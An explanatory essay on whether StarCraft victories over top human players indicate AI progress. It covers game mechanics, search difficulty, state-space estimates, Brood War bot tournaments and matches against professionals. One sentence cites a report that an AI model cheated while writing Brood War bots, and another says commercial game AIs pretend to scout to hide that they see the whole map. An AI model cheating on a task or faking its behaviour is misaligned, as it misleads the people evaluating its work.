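# StarCraft victories over top human players as indicators of AI progress

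## StarCraft, its champions and what a milestone is meant to show

StarCraft is a series of science-fiction computer strategy games from Blizzard Entertainment. The two that matter to AI research are StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the first StarCraft, and StarCraft II, a separate game released in 2010. Both are real-time strategy (RTS) games, in which players build an economy and an army and fight at the same time, without taking turns.

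Researchers took up StarCraft as a test for AI because few board games still challenged programs. *Multi-platform Version of StarCraft* (Šustr, Malý and Čertický, 2018) noted that programs already played Go and poker at superhuman level, and that attention was moving to real-time strategy (RTS) games as a harder test. Researchers also hoped the work would be useful beyond games. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, described an RTS game as a simplified version of settings like road traffic or finance, where nobody sees everything and conditions keep changing. We might therefore learn something about AI in general from a program that beat the best human players. Whether we would depends on what the game requires of a player, who the beaten human was, and a chain of reasoning that people seldom spell out.

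### How a game runs

Serious competition is one against one, and each player picks one of three races. Terran units are versatile, Protoss units are strong but slow and expensive to produce, and the insect-like Zerg rely on large numbers of cheap, weak units. Workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on units, buildings that unlock stronger units, and research that improves units. Ontañón and colleagues count 30 to 35 types of unit and building for each race and put a typical game at about 25 minutes. A player wins by destroying the other's army and base, though in professional play the loser usually concedes first.

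Brood War advances 24 times a second, so a player can in principle act every 42 milliseconds, and both players give orders at the same time. Many orders help only later. By the time newly ordered soldiers are ready, the situation may have changed. Players also have imperfect information, because a "fog of war" hides every part of the map where they have no units, so they have to send units to see what their opponent is doing.

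A few minutes into a game, a Terran player may have enough minerals for one major purchase. A second base would bring in more income later but provide no immediate defence. The player could instead spend the minerals on soldiers and attack at once, which players call a rush. A rush tends to beat an opponent who has just spent minerals on a second base, but it fails against one who has prepared a defence, leaving the attacker poorer than if he had not attacked.

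The right choice therefore depends on something the player cannot see. He can send a worker across the map to scout, losing whatever it would have mined, but what it finds may mislead him. Suppose the scout finds no barracks (the building that trains soldiers) in the enemy's base. The opponent may be greedy, or may have built the barracks close to the scouting player's own base, a trick known as a proxy. In *NeuroPAL*, O'Connor, Lee and Parker (2025) saw programs arrive at proxy barracks through artificial evolution. Even accurate scouting does not settle what the opponent intends, which Ontañón and colleagues treat as a separate source of uncertainty that a player can only guess at from a model of the opponent.

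When a player attacks, the fight depends on micro, the control of units in combat, such as pulling back a wounded soldier or alternately shooting and retreating so that a slower enemy never gets close. Meanwhile, the base needs macro, the running of the economy and production. While the player attends to the battle, the factories at home may stand idle. Ontañón and colleagues estimate that a player changes strategy about every three minutes, tactics about every thirty seconds, and the behaviour of single units about once a second.

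These layers affect one another. A player with superb micro can succeed with a rush that would be a blunder for someone else, because five of his soldiers fight as effectively as eight of theirs. This makes it hard to tell from a finished game whether the winner was the better strategist or the faster player.

### Speed and rank

The usual measure of a player's speed is actions per minute (APM), the number of commands the player issues per minute. Ontañón and colleagues' diagram of the game lists 300 APM next to the level of unit control. At that rate, a player would issue 7,500 commands in a typical 25-minute game. APM includes every command, useful or not, so a player who nervously clicks the same spot five times has performed five actions.

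The standard measure of skill is the ladder, a public ranking system that pairs players of similar strength online. In StarCraft II, each player has a matchmaking rating (MMR) that rises with wins, by more when the opponent is strong, and falls with losses. The ladder also sorts players into leagues. The top league, Grandmaster, has room for only a couple of hundred players in each region.

Brood War players long used a third-party ladder called iCCup, which graded them from E up through A+ to Olympic. Its grades give a fair idea of how strong bots (programs that play the game) were in about 2013. According to Ontañón and colleagues, the best bots ranked between D and D+, average amateurs between C+ and B, and professionals between A− and A+.

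Grandmaster is a very high rank, but hundreds of people hold it at any moment, and many of them would lose badly to a leading professional. Reaching Grandmaster, beating a professional and beating the world champion are different achievements, each harder than the last.

### Two games, two kinds of champion

According to O'Connor and colleagues, Brood War lacks StarCraft II's automated unit control and unlimited selection groups, so players must direct by hand, a few units at a time, actions that take a single command in the newer game. They argue that this makes Brood War harder for AI as well. Programs have to manage units one by one through a lower-level interface, which provides less organised information about the state of the game.

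That argument is only partly convincing. A program's commands don't pass through a mouse, and Ontañón and colleagues point out that a program can give orders to any number of units at once. The missing conveniences mostly hinder human players, and might even favour a program playing against one. O'Connor and colleagues also say that AI researchers have explored StarCraft II more thoroughly. That difference in effort could explain much of the difference in results.

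The two games have separate professional scenes, and "world champion" means something different in each. Strictly, a world champion is the current winner of a game's most important international event. Professional Brood War is concentrated in South Korea, so the sensible equivalent is the winner of the leading Korean league. Since 2016 that has been the ASL, run by the streaming company SOOP, which has outlasted both the older Proleague and the main professional teams. 남 (2026), in *SOOP, 게임 넘어 스포츠로…리그 만들고 팬덤 잇는다*, reported that Kim Min-chul won the ASL's 22nd season on 17 October 2026, in front of about 1,500 people at a Seoul ice rink. He is the first player to win the title five times.

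The matches leading up to that final show how closely matched the top players are. In the previous season's final, Lee Young-ho, known as Flash, won the first two games against Park Sang-hyun but lost the match 4–3 (The Korea Herald, *Veteran Zerg champion defends title at ASL Season 21*, 2026). One season later Park, now the defending champion, won the first two games of his semi-final against Kim but lost the next four (문, *SOOP, '구글플레이 ASL 시즌 22' 17일 잠실 롯데월드 아이스링크서 결승전*, 2026). A program that won two quick games against a champion would have done no more than Lee and Park did in matches they lost.

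The StarCraft II world title has become harder to define. Joona Sotala of Finland, who plays as Serral, won the 2025 Esports World Cup in Riyadh, beating Kim Doh-woo of South Korea 5–2 in the final. The organiser's report, *StarCraft II At EWC 25 Champion* (Esports World Cup, 2025), counts this as his third world championship, more than anyone else has won. But Fudge had already reported that April, in *StarCraft II Joins Esports World Cup and Exits ESL Pro Tour* (2025), that the game's main international circuit was ending, and the 2026 Esports World Cup left the game out (Insider Gaming, *StarCraft II Won't Be At EWC 2026*, 2026).

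The GSL, a Korean league that dates from 2010, is now partly crowdfunded by its fans, and ZDNet Korea's *SOOP, 인텔과 함께하는 '2026 GSL 시즌1' 막 올라* (2026) still ranks it as the best StarCraft II competition in the world. 문 (2026) reports in *SOOP, '스타크래프트2' 글로벌 대회 2개 연속 한국어 독점 중계* that a smaller international series scheduled its finals for London in November 2026 and that Serral had qualified. None of the 2026 coverage calls any of these events a world championship, so Serral remains the most recent holder of such a title. Anyone who now sets "beat the StarCraft II world champion" as a test for AI would have to specify which event decides the title.

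### From a victory to a claim about AI

A milestone is a stated threshold, such as beating the best human, that people take as a sign of progress when it is crossed. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) defines a "milestone challenge" more narrowly, as one specific problem in one environment under fixed constraints. It contrasts this with a benchmark, which is a set of test cases that together probe different abilities. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue crossed a milestone when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

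An indicator is a different thing: a result that someone uses as evidence about something wider than itself, in this case the general state of AI. A milestone can be a splendid piece of engineering and still be a poor indicator. To get from "a program won" to "AI has advanced", four things have to be true:

1. The opponent was among the best.
2. The contest tested the skill of interest.
3. The method was not peculiar to the game.
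4. Success in the game goes with success elsewhere.

The opponent's standing is the easiest of these to check, since titles and ratings are public. It also matters how many games the two sides played, whether the human played his usual race, and whether he could study the program beforehand, as he would a human rival.

It is much less clear whether the contest tested the right skill. Volz and Naujoks observe that no clear mapping exists between a game and particular abilities, because playing well usually takes several at once. If the skill of interest is planning against a hidden opponent, a victory won through flawless micro is little evidence of it. They propose choosing enough different tasks that the ability in question is the only one all of them require. A match against a champion is nearly the reverse, a single task that requires many abilities at once. A one-against-one match also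 cannot test collaboration between several AIs, which early work on RTS games listed among the main research problems.

The significance of a win also depends on how the bot was made. A scripted bot follows its programmer's rules, and the programmer may know a great deal about StarCraft. If such a bot beat a champion, much of the credit would belong to human knowledge of that one game. Ontañón and colleagues found that researchers commonly coded known strategies into their bots, which then only had to choose among them.

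Machine learning doesn't remove the problem. In O'Connor and colleagues' system, an evolved neural network decides what to build and when to attack, but code adapted from SteamHammer, an established bot, carries out those decisions. They trained the network on one map, with Terrans on both sides, against an opponent that comes with the game. What it learned may well be real, but it is a long way from a general ability to plan. The largest systems are even harder to assess. Volz and Naujoks point out that these often combine several interacting components with large datasets and expensive computation, and that usually only one such system exists, so nobody can run the comparisons that would show which part produced the result.

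The record of game-playing methods gives some reason for caution about whether success in StarCraft will carry over to other fields. Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that picks a move by sampling many possible continuations, did well in game-playing competitions for over a decade. Yet Volz and Naujoks report that it had far less impact on the commercial games industry, possibly because studios on tight budgets could not afford to test whether it would help. If a method has trouble moving from research games to commercial ones, its usefulness in traffic or finance can't be assumed.

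A StarCraft victory might still be a decent indicator of AI progress even if the winning method were useless for anything else. Such victories may tend to arrive when more computing power, money and research talent are improving many kinds of AI at once. The victory would then be a result of general progress rather than a cause of it, and nobody would need to settle what skill the match had tested. But this is a claim about a pattern across many games and many years, and StarCraft alone can provide only one or two data points.

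In StarCraft II, Google DeepMind's AlphaStar won several show matches against professionals and then reached Grandmaster level on the European ladder in 2019, according to Volz and Naujoks, who do not say that it beat a reigning world champion. For Brood War, news searches reaching into late 2026 found no comparable victory, though they were too few to rule one out. In a 2017 match at Sejong University in Seoul, the professional beat the bots. The newest evidence, from October 2026, comes from a contest without human players. Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reports that AI models had an hour to write their own Brood War bots, and none had yet overtaken the best bot by a human programmer.

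## Why StarCraft looks harder than chess and Go on paper

Michael Buro, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, proposed RTS games as a challenge for AI in a two-page conference paper in 2003. He soon expanded the argument with Timothy Furtak in *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research*. They observed that the world-class game programs of the time mostly played slow, turn-based games with nothing hidden, where a computer could outdo human planning by "mere enumeration". They thought RTS games would require something closer to human planning.

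One example comes from Warcraft II, an older Blizzard game. Strips of trees seal each player into a corner of the map, and there is a gold mine in the middle. Human players soon see that they should cut through the trees at once and seize the mine. The computer player started chopping only after it had run out of gold, and it lost. The plan is easy to state, but carrying it out takes a long series of small orders, none of which helps until the way is clear.

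Ontañón and colleagues made the case for Brood War in their survey a decade later. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues made it again for the newer game in *StarCraft II* (2017), when DeepMind and Blizzard released software for training programs to play it. These later accounts include enormous estimates of StarCraft's size, but the stronger part of the argument is probably the one about look-ahead search, a method that had worked very well in board games.

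### How programs look ahead in chess and Go

A chess program chooses its move with a procedure called minimax. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on until time runs short. It then scores the final positions, using features such as the pieces left on the board, and works backwards, assuming the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program and picking its own best move given those replies.

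Ontañón and colleagues put chess at about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns per game. Looking ten turns ahead would mean examining 35¹⁰ lines of play, or about 2.8 quadrillion. Most of that work is unnecessary, because once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the others. On a forum for chess programmers, syzygy (2025) explains in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* that if a program always looked at the best moves first, it would need to examine only about twice the square root of the full number. For ten turns that is about 105 million lines, which a computer can manage. Prantare (2018), in *An Introduction to Game-Playing Systems and StarCraft II*, notes that chess engines on personal computers now consistently beat experts, using techniques similar to Deep Blue's.

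Go has up to 300 moves per turn and lasts 150 to 200 turns, so a program has to search more selectively. For AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict the moves of human players. AlphaGo then used the network's suggestions to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. This let the search focus on plausible moves.

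In chess and Go, the program has the exact position and can compute what each move will do to it. It can also spend minutes computing while the board stays the same.

### What goes wrong in StarCraft

Minimax works only if the players take turns. *Experiments with Game Tree Search in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Ontañón, 2012) gives this as one reason minimax can't be applied directly to an RTS game, and proposes a real-time variant. Suppose two players each choose in secret between a rush, a strong defence and a second base. As in the earlier example, the rush beats the second base but fails against the defence. The second base tends to beat the defence, because the defender has spent resources on soldiers he didn't need while his opponent's income grew.

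The program should vary its choice unpredictably, but ordinary minimax can't produce that strategy. If the search lets the opponent move second, every choice looks like a loss because the opponent always has the right answer, and if it lets the program move second, every choice looks like a win. StarCraft also has no clear point "after my move" at which to score the position, because orders take time to complete and overlap.

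StarCraft also runs in real time, so a search that takes two seconds produces an answer to a situation that is 48 frames out of date. Churchill, Saffidine and Buro built a version of chess-style search that handles simultaneous and overlapping orders. For fights of eight units against eight, it ran in under 50 milliseconds, a limit only slightly longer than one frame of Brood War. But a full-sized army can have up to 200 units on each side, and the search did not cover the economy.

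Hidden information multiplies the work again. A chess program searches forward from one position, but a StarCraft program would have to search from every position consistent with what it has seen. Poker players face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In Texas hold'em, a player who has seen only his own two cards knows his opponent holds one of 1,225 possible pairs, while a StarCraft player who hasn't scouted for two minutes can't list everything the opponent might have.

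A standard mathematical framework for choosing actions under this kind of uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the program keeps a probability for each possible state. Ontañón and colleagues say that StarCraft has too many states for anyone to apply this framework directly. According to their survey, the tactical searches that researchers had tried by 2013 all assumed complete information. Most computer opponents in commercial RTS games see the whole map, and some pretend to scout so that the human player won't notice.

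The delay between a decision and its result makes both search and learning harder. Looking ten turns ahead is useful in chess, but ten frames of Brood War last less than half a second. To determine whether a second base is worth building, a program would have to look minutes ahead, and three minutes is 4,320 frames.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for winning and does not need to look ahead. But it finds out whether it won only when the game ends, and then has to work out which of several thousand actions contributed to the result. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues offered an alternative reward, a running score that adds up the player's resources, research, units and buildings. The score gives more frequent feedback, but it only partly tracks who is winning. Their early programs reached roughly a novice's level in small training scenarios and made no significant progress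 in the full game.

The AlphaStar team describe a related problem. Suppose a program has learned to build ground units and control them well. If it tries aircraft, it will control them badly at first and lose more often, so it learns to avoid them. To discover that aircraft are good, it would have to stumble on a precise sequence of thousands of steps, which is very unlikely. AlphaStar avoided this largely by learning from human games first.

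### Strategies that go round in circles

Defending beats rushing, an early second base beats defending, and rushing beats an early second base, as in rock, paper, scissors. In self-play, a program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, and it can get stuck in this cycle. If it keeps losing to rushes, it may learn to defend. The next version learns to beat the defence by expanding early, and the version after that goes back to rushing. Each version beats the one before, so the program seems to be improving, even though it is back where it started after three rounds.

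The AlphaStar project gives some idea of how common such circles are. It created almost 900 programs, including "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the others. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million circles of three programs, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time. That many programs can form about 121 million trios, so at most a few in every hundred were circular.

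Nearly all of the three million circles included at least one exploiter, a specialist with one unusual plan. Only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents, the all-round players that the project was trying to produce. Newer main agents also consistently beat older ones, so strong all-round players can still form something close to an ordinary ranking.

Beating a champion is weaker evidence of a program's overall strength in StarCraft than in chess. A chess program that beats the world champion will almost certainly beat a weaker grandmaster. A StarCraft program could beat the champion and then lose to a lesser player who used an odd strategy it had never faced. A short match against one opponent won't reveal this weakness.

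### Counting the states

The best-known number in this literature is an estimate of how many situations can arise in a game of Brood War. Ontañón and colleagues calculated it from the units' positions alone. A common map size is 128 by 128, or 16,384 squares, and two players with 200 units each have 400 units in total. If every unit can stand on any square, the number of arrangements is 16,384 to the power of 400, or about 10¹⁶⁸⁵. The estimate leaves out each unit's health, energy and current orders, so each arrangement corresponds to many possible game states.

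In one respect, though, the estimate is too high. It treats every unit as distinct, so swapping two identical soldiers counts as a new state. A safer lower bound treats all 400 units as identical and allows one per square. There are about 10⁸¹⁵ ways to choose 400 squares out of 16,384. If half the map were impassable, there would still be about 10⁶⁹⁰.

For comparison, Ontañón and colleagues give the usual figures of 10⁵⁰ states for chess, 10⁸⁰ for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. Tromp drew two million chess positions at random, worked out with other programmers which of them could arise in a real game, and from that estimated about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. The usual chess figure is therefore about 200,000 times too large, but either way StarCraft has vastly more states than any of these games.

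### Counting the actions

Estimates of the number of possible actions vary much more. Ontañón and colleagues assume that a player controls 50 to 200 units, each with about ten sensible orders available in any frame. Since a program can order them all at once, it has between 10⁵⁰ and 10²⁰⁰ possible combinations of orders per frame. A 25-minute game has 36,000 frames, which gives at least 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences of play, compared with about 10¹²³ for chess.

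In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues put the number of possible actions in StarCraft II at about 10⁸, a factor of 10⁴² below the estimate for Brood War. Two years later, the AlphaStar team put it at about 10²⁶. StarCraft II and Brood War are different games, but the estimates differ mainly because each group gave the player a different set of controls.

| Game and controls | States | Choices per decision | Decisions per game |
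|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 10⁵⁰ | 35 | 80 |
| Go | 10¹⁷⁰ | 30 to 300 | 150 to 200 |
| Brood War, with orders to every unit at once | 10¹⁶⁸⁵ | 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ | 36,000 |
| StarCraft II, with mouse-style commands | no estimate | 10⁸ | thousands |
| StarCraft II, with AlphaStar's commands | no estimate | 10²⁶ | thousands |

With the 2017 controls, a program selects units and gives them orders in separate steps, much as a person does with a mouse. AlphaStar could specify any group of its units, an order, a target and the time of its next action in one command. The Brood War estimate is based on a separate order for every unit in every frame. The number of possible actions changes so much with the controls that we can't learn much from it about how hard it is to play StarCraft well.

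Many of the actions counted in the 2017 controls also amount to the same thing. One command selects units by drawing a box around them. On a 64 by 64 grid, each of the two corners that define the box can be in 4,096 places, which gives nearly 17 million boxes. But if there are ten units on the screen, the boxes can select at most 1,024 different groups, so nearly all of the boxes duplicate others.

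The duplication doesn't remove the difficulty, however. The AlphaStar team found that some standard corrections used in reinforcement learning became inefficient because "distinct actions can result in similar (or even identical) behaviour". A learning program has to discover that two boxes select the same soldiers, which a human sees at once.

### Whether size means difficulty

A game's size makes it hard only if the differences between the options matter and there is no simple way to tell which options are better. If two players each write down a 2,000-digit number and the larger number wins, each player has more possible moves than StarCraft has states, by the survey's estimate, but a child could play perfectly by writing 2,000 nines.

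The order in which programs became superhuman at real games doesn't follow size very closely either. Go has about 10⁹⁰ times as many states as no-limit poker, yet the paper that Šustr and colleagues cite for superhuman Go came out in 2016, a year before the one they cite for poker. The hidden cards presumably held poker programs back.

Most differences between states in StarCraft don't matter. If a soldier guarding a base stands one square further to the left, that counts as a new state, but neither player would change his plan. If a player instead thinks of the map as 20 regions and the two armies together as ten groups of units, there are 20¹⁰ arrangements, or about 10¹³, far fewer than the legal positions in chess. That description leaves out a lot, and the difficulty is knowing which details are safe to ignore, since one square can decide a fight if it brings a soldier within range of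 a tank.

Buro seems to have seen this early. In his paper with Furtak, he remarked that most moves in the classic board games affect the whole game, whereas RTS games consist of many small actions, so a program would have to plan in a simplified version of the world. In *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, Buro and Churchill (2012) wrote that complexity by itself is "not a convincing motivation" for studying these games. They were interested in the fact that people beat the machines despite the complexity, and they suspected that people did it by thinking in layers of abstraction.

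Several researchers tried to give programs similar layers. In *Game Tree Search Based on Non-Deterministic Action Scripts in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Barriga, Stanescu and Buro used scripts for routine play but left certain choices open. A script might leave open whether to attack or expand, and a look-ahead search would then compare the two. This makes the search much smaller, but the program can only consider plans that somebody has written into a script. Churchill and colleagues also found that the scripts programmers commonly used for combat were easy to exploit.

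Search also requires predicting what each action will do. In chess, the rules determine this exactly. In StarCraft, a program needs a model of the game and of an opponent it can't fully see, and errors in these models add up as the search goes deeper. AlphaStar didn't use look-ahead search during play, and its developers considered avoiding imperfect models an advantage of their approach.

Lack of effort may explain why programs played RTS games so badly in 2003, but it can't easily explain why they were still weak in 2017. Buro and Furtak pointed out that year that game companies gave AI only about 15% of the processor's time and memory, and that researchers had no competitions to motivate them, as chess researchers had. They thought there was a good chance of a strong program within a couple of years. Annual competitions began in 2006 and moved to StarCraft in 2010, but according to Vinyals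 and colleagues, amateurs could still beat the best StarCraft bots in 2017.

There is a fairly strong theoretical case that the techniques that won at chess and Go could not simply be applied to StarCraft, and that a program would need something else to beat the best players. A victory would therefore be informative, provided the program won through better strategy.

StarCraft may not be harder than chess and Go for a computer. Blizzard designed it for people, who can look at only one part of the map at a time and can give only a limited number of orders. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the most successful bots before AlphaStar used abilities that no human has, such as issuing tens of thousands of commands a minute or seeing the entire map at once. A program like that may win through micro (fast, precise control of units) alone, without a clever plan, however many states the game has.

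## Brood War: program tournaments and matches against professionals

In October 2017, a Korean professional beat a Brood War bot in less than six minutes, even though the bot was at one point issuing 19,000 commands a minute, or about 13 per frame. The bot had recently finished second in a tournament of 20 programs.

Bots had played more than 170,000 tournament games against one another by early 2018, based on the yearly counts in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues. Published games against people number only in the hundreds, and very few of those people were professionals.

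### How the competitions began

Brood War came with no official way for an outside program to play it. In 2009, programmers released the Brood War Application Programming Interface (BWAPI), built by reverse engineering the game. Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* says that BWAPI reads the game's memory to find out what is happening and writes to that memory to give orders. The *Additional Information* for IEEE CoG, one of the later competitions, describes the interface as a back door into the game and says that Blizzard consented to its use.

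Ben Weber of the University of California, Santa Cruz, organised the first competition in 2010 at AIIDE, an academic conference on AI and digital entertainment. He started every game by hand on two laptops. Programs competed in two unit-control contests, a simplified game without the fog of war, and the full game. MimicBot won the simplified game by copying its opponent's build order, which it could see because nothing was hidden.

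Overmind, built by a team at Berkeley, won the full-game competition. It used mutalisks, a fast flying unit, to pick off anything the enemy left undefended. Human players usually clump their mutalisks so that the enemy can't single out a wounded one. The Berkeley team noticed that some mutalisks in a clump don't fire, so Overmind kept its mutalisks moving instead, according to EIS Blog's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010).

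Overmind didn't return the next year. Its creators said early rushes by any of the three races had turned out to beat it easily, and they didn't want to publish their code, which the rules now required. The best bot of 2010 therefore had a weakness that hadn't shown up in a knockout tournament of about 60 games.

### How the tournaments rank bots

Participants complained that the 2010 results depended too much on lucky pairings. In 2011, Churchill and Michael Buro took over the AIIDE competition and replaced the knockout with a round robin, in which every bot plays every other bot equally often and the bot with the highest win rate takes first place. New software ran the games automatically. By 2017, the competition had 28 bots, and each pair played 110 games, for a total of 41,580.

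The second series began in 2011 at the IEEE's conference on computational intelligence in games (CIG, later renamed CoG). Until 2016, the organizers kept the maps secret to discourage programmers from writing bots that only worked on particular maps. The third series, the Student StarCraft AI Tournament (SSCAIT), started as coursework for 50 students in Bratislava. It holds a tournament each winter and runs a ladder for the rest of the year, streaming one game at a time so that programmers can see how their bots lose and fix them. BASIL, a later ladder for bots, also runs continuously but doesn't broadcast its games live, so it can run far more of them.

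Since 2012, AIIDE has let bots save files between games, so a bot can record which strategies worked against each opponent. This has a large effect on the rankings. In 2017, the bot Iron led for most of the tournament but did not learn from earlier games, and its win rate slowly fell as others adapted. ZZZKBot and PurpleWave overtook it around round 85 of 110, so Iron would have won if the tournament had ended before then. The final win rates were 83.1% for ZZZKBot, 82.5% for PurpleWave and 81.5% for Iron.

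The winner also depends on whether the organisers rank bots by total wins or by head-to-head results. In 2015, UAlbertaBot, which Churchill helped to write, won more than half of its games against every other entrant. It still came fourth because it won only about two thirds of its games against some of the weakest bots, which the leaders beat more reliably.

### What a typical bot contains

Most bots split the game into smaller problems and handle each with separate code. All 15 of the 2017 bots that Čertický and colleagues describe use hand-written rules somewhere, though many combine them with search or learning.

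A bot usually starts from a build order, a list of what to build and in what sequence. An early version of ZZZKBot, for example, gathered 200 minerals, built a spawning pool and sent a stream of zerglings (small attackers that take few minerals to build) at the enemy. UAlbertaBot instead works out its build orders during the game, by searching for a quick way to reach a goal such as a certain number of soldiers.

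Before a fight, many bots run a combat simulation, a simplified model of the battle that estimates which side would win. UAlbertaBot had no simulation in 2011. It waited until it had a set number of zealots (Protoss foot soldiers), then kept sending them at the enemy base and never retreated. From 2012 it simulated each battle, attacked if the simulation predicted a win, and otherwise retreated.

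Scouting rules determine what a bot builds based on what it sees. For instance, if it sees aircraft, it builds anti-aircraft defences. Some bots go further. McRave, for example, bases all its decisions on the enemy's current mix of units. Rules like these work only in situations the programmer anticipated.

Many bots also choose their opening strategy by a formula. UAlbertaBot had three rushes in 2012 and chose among them with a standard method called UCB1. For each strategy, the method calculates

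w/n + √(2 ln N / n)

where w is the number of wins with that strategy, n is the number of times the bot has tried it and N is the total number of games against that opponent. The first part favours strategies that have worked, and the second favours strategies that the bot has seldom tried.

Suppose a bot has won 9 of 12 games with its zealot rush and 1 of 4 with each of two other rushes. The zealot rush scores 1.46 and the others 1.47, so the bot tries one of the weaker rushes again. Retrying weaker rushes makes sense if the bot has many games left, but it wins fewer games in the meantime. UAlbertaBot raised its win rate from 60% to 68.6% during the 2012 tournament but still finished third. Churchill says it would have come second if it had used the zealot rush every time.

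### Games against people, 2010 to 2015

At the 2010 competition, the top bots played an exhibition against =DoGo=, who had competed in the 2001 World Cyber Games, then a major international tournament. He beat them, though no report gives a game-by-game score. The Escapist's *StarCraft AI Competition Yields Some Awesome Results* says that most of the bots gave him little trouble but the best were harder to beat.

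The bots did better when unit control was all that mattered. A player on EIS Blog, who called himself hardcore but nowhere near professional, played the winner of the first unit-control contest. The bot won six of their eight battles. It is hard to say how much that advantage helps in a full game, since a bot with excellent control can still build the wrong army.

The following year's CIG conference, in Seoul, included a demonstration game against Seo Ji-hoon, a professional with the CJ Entus team. TU Dortmund's *10 Bots* (2011) mentions the game but not the result. Churchill's history mentions matches against humans at AIIDE in 2012 and 2015 but doesn't give scores.

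There is a better account of the games held alongside CIG in 2015. In-Suk Oh, one of the organisers and a former StarCraft II professional, played most of the entrants, including the top three. Farooq, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *StarCraft AI Competition*, describe how each of those three lost:

- ZZZKBot, the winner, attacked early with zerglings. Oh defended easily, and the bot had no way to recover once its rush had failed.
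- Tscmoo, in second place, planned to build aircraft. Oh scouted the buildings it needed for them and prepared a counter, but the bot carried on with its plan.
- Overkill, in third place, lost in much the same way as tscmoo.

Oh's games show that a good player could beat these bots, but he was only one person, and his professional experience was in StarCraft II. *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of bots against people. In it, 15 novices, 15 medium players and 15 experts played against 18 of the best bots from AIIDE 2011 to 2015. Each person played one game against each of six bots, for a total of 270 games.

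The humans won 237 of those games, or 88%. Novices lost 25 of their 90 games, medium players 7, and experts 1. The study counted anyone who had won at least 70% of his online games as an expert. Few of the experts had any link to professional play (the study mentions three with a semi-professional licence and one who had trained with a professional team), so the best professionals would probably have lost even less often.

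### Song Byung-gu at Sejong University

On 31 October 2017, Song Byung-gu played four bots at Sejong University in Seoul. Song was a 29-year-old professional who had won the World Cyber Games in 2007. *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft—for Now* (Kim and Lee, 2017) called the event the world's first contest between AI systems and professionals, but the 2011 demonstration game makes that doubtful.

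He faced ZZZKBot from Australia, tscmoo from Norway, Facebook's CherryPi, and MJBOT, which a team at Sejong had been developing since June specifically to play humans. He won all four games in a total of 27 minutes according to Tyson (2017), *Humans still reign supreme in StarCraft gaming*, or slightly less according to Fudzilla's *Humans can still beat AI in StarCraft*. The shortest game lasted four and a half minutes.

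The longest game, at about ten and a half minutes, was against MJBOT. Lee reports in *AI still has long way to go* that Song partly blamed nerves, since it was his first game. He also said that MJBOT had prepared for his attacks and arranged its troops better than he had expected. He found the bots' play rigid and their decisions in combat poor. Tscmoo reached 19,000 commands a minute, but its speed didn't make up for its poor decisions.

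Four games are a small sample. Even if each bot had a 40% chance of winning, Song would have won all four games about 13% of the time. The result is more convincing because the games were so short and because experts almost never lost in the earlier studies.

Two amateurs also played that day, according to Čertický and colleagues, who mention only three of the bots and leave out CherryPi. A middle-level player, rated about 1500 on the ladder, lost to all three. A novice, rated about 1100, lost to ZZZKBot and tscmoo but beat MJBOT because a programming error kept it from finishing the game. By then the bots were a real challenge for ordinary players, though Song had little trouble with them.

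### Why the bots lost

Most of the bots chose a plan at the start of a game and followed it to the end. After recording a loss, they might choose a different plan for the next game, but few could change plans mid-game. This approach suits a tournament in which the same two programs meet 110 times, but it is much less useful against a person who plays each bot once and can recognize its plan within a few minutes.

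CherryPi's run in the winter 2017–18 SSCAIT shows how much bots can gain between games. It lost 0–3 to KillerBot in an early round, came back through the losers' bracket and beat KillerBot 4–2 in the final. A human rival would also have learned from the first match, and might well have learned more than CherryPi did. Farooq and colleagues think it unlikely that one person would beat another with the same strategy more than once, whereas a winning bot could do so repeatedly.

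Bots were also easy to deceive. In one match, a human noticed that a bot's units chased his zergling whenever it came close, so he used it to lead them all over the map while he built up his army for the final attack. Čertický and colleagues suggest that the bot may have kept calculating, correctly, that its army could beat one zergling. A combat simulation predicts who would win a fight but doesn't measure whether the fight is worth having.

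The experts in the 2018 study also saw bots make the opposite mistake, giving up an important position to avoid small losses, because the bots judged each battle by the units they would lose in it. A strong human will sacrifice a few units to hold a position that matters later. Doing so requires judging how the rest of the game will go, and the bots simulated only the next fight. They also ignored the terrain and kept building units poorly suited to the enemy's army, even after scouting it.

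By 2015, some bots used scouting to adjust their plans, and experts in the study rated their early build orders fairly highly. The bots were weakest later in the game, when their programmers' prepared responses ran out.

### Why a tournament can't show human level

Chess players and some bot ladders, including SSCAIT's, use Elo ratings. If one player is rated d points above another, the Elo formula predicts that he will win a share of their games equal to

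1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points, for instance, means winning about 91% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every bot's rating would change none of the predictions. Games among bots therefore can't show whether the top bot plays like a novice or a champion. A rating of 2,500 on a bot ladder can't be compared with a rating of 2,500 on a human one unless bots and humans have played enough games against each other.

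One StarCraft bot's win over a particular human tells us little about how other bots would do against that player, because strength in the game is not a single quantity. In the 2011 AIIDE tournament, Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat Aiur in 29 of 30, and Aiur beat Skynet in 19 of 30. ZZZKBot won several bot tournaments with a rush, but experienced humans know how to stop that sort of attack.

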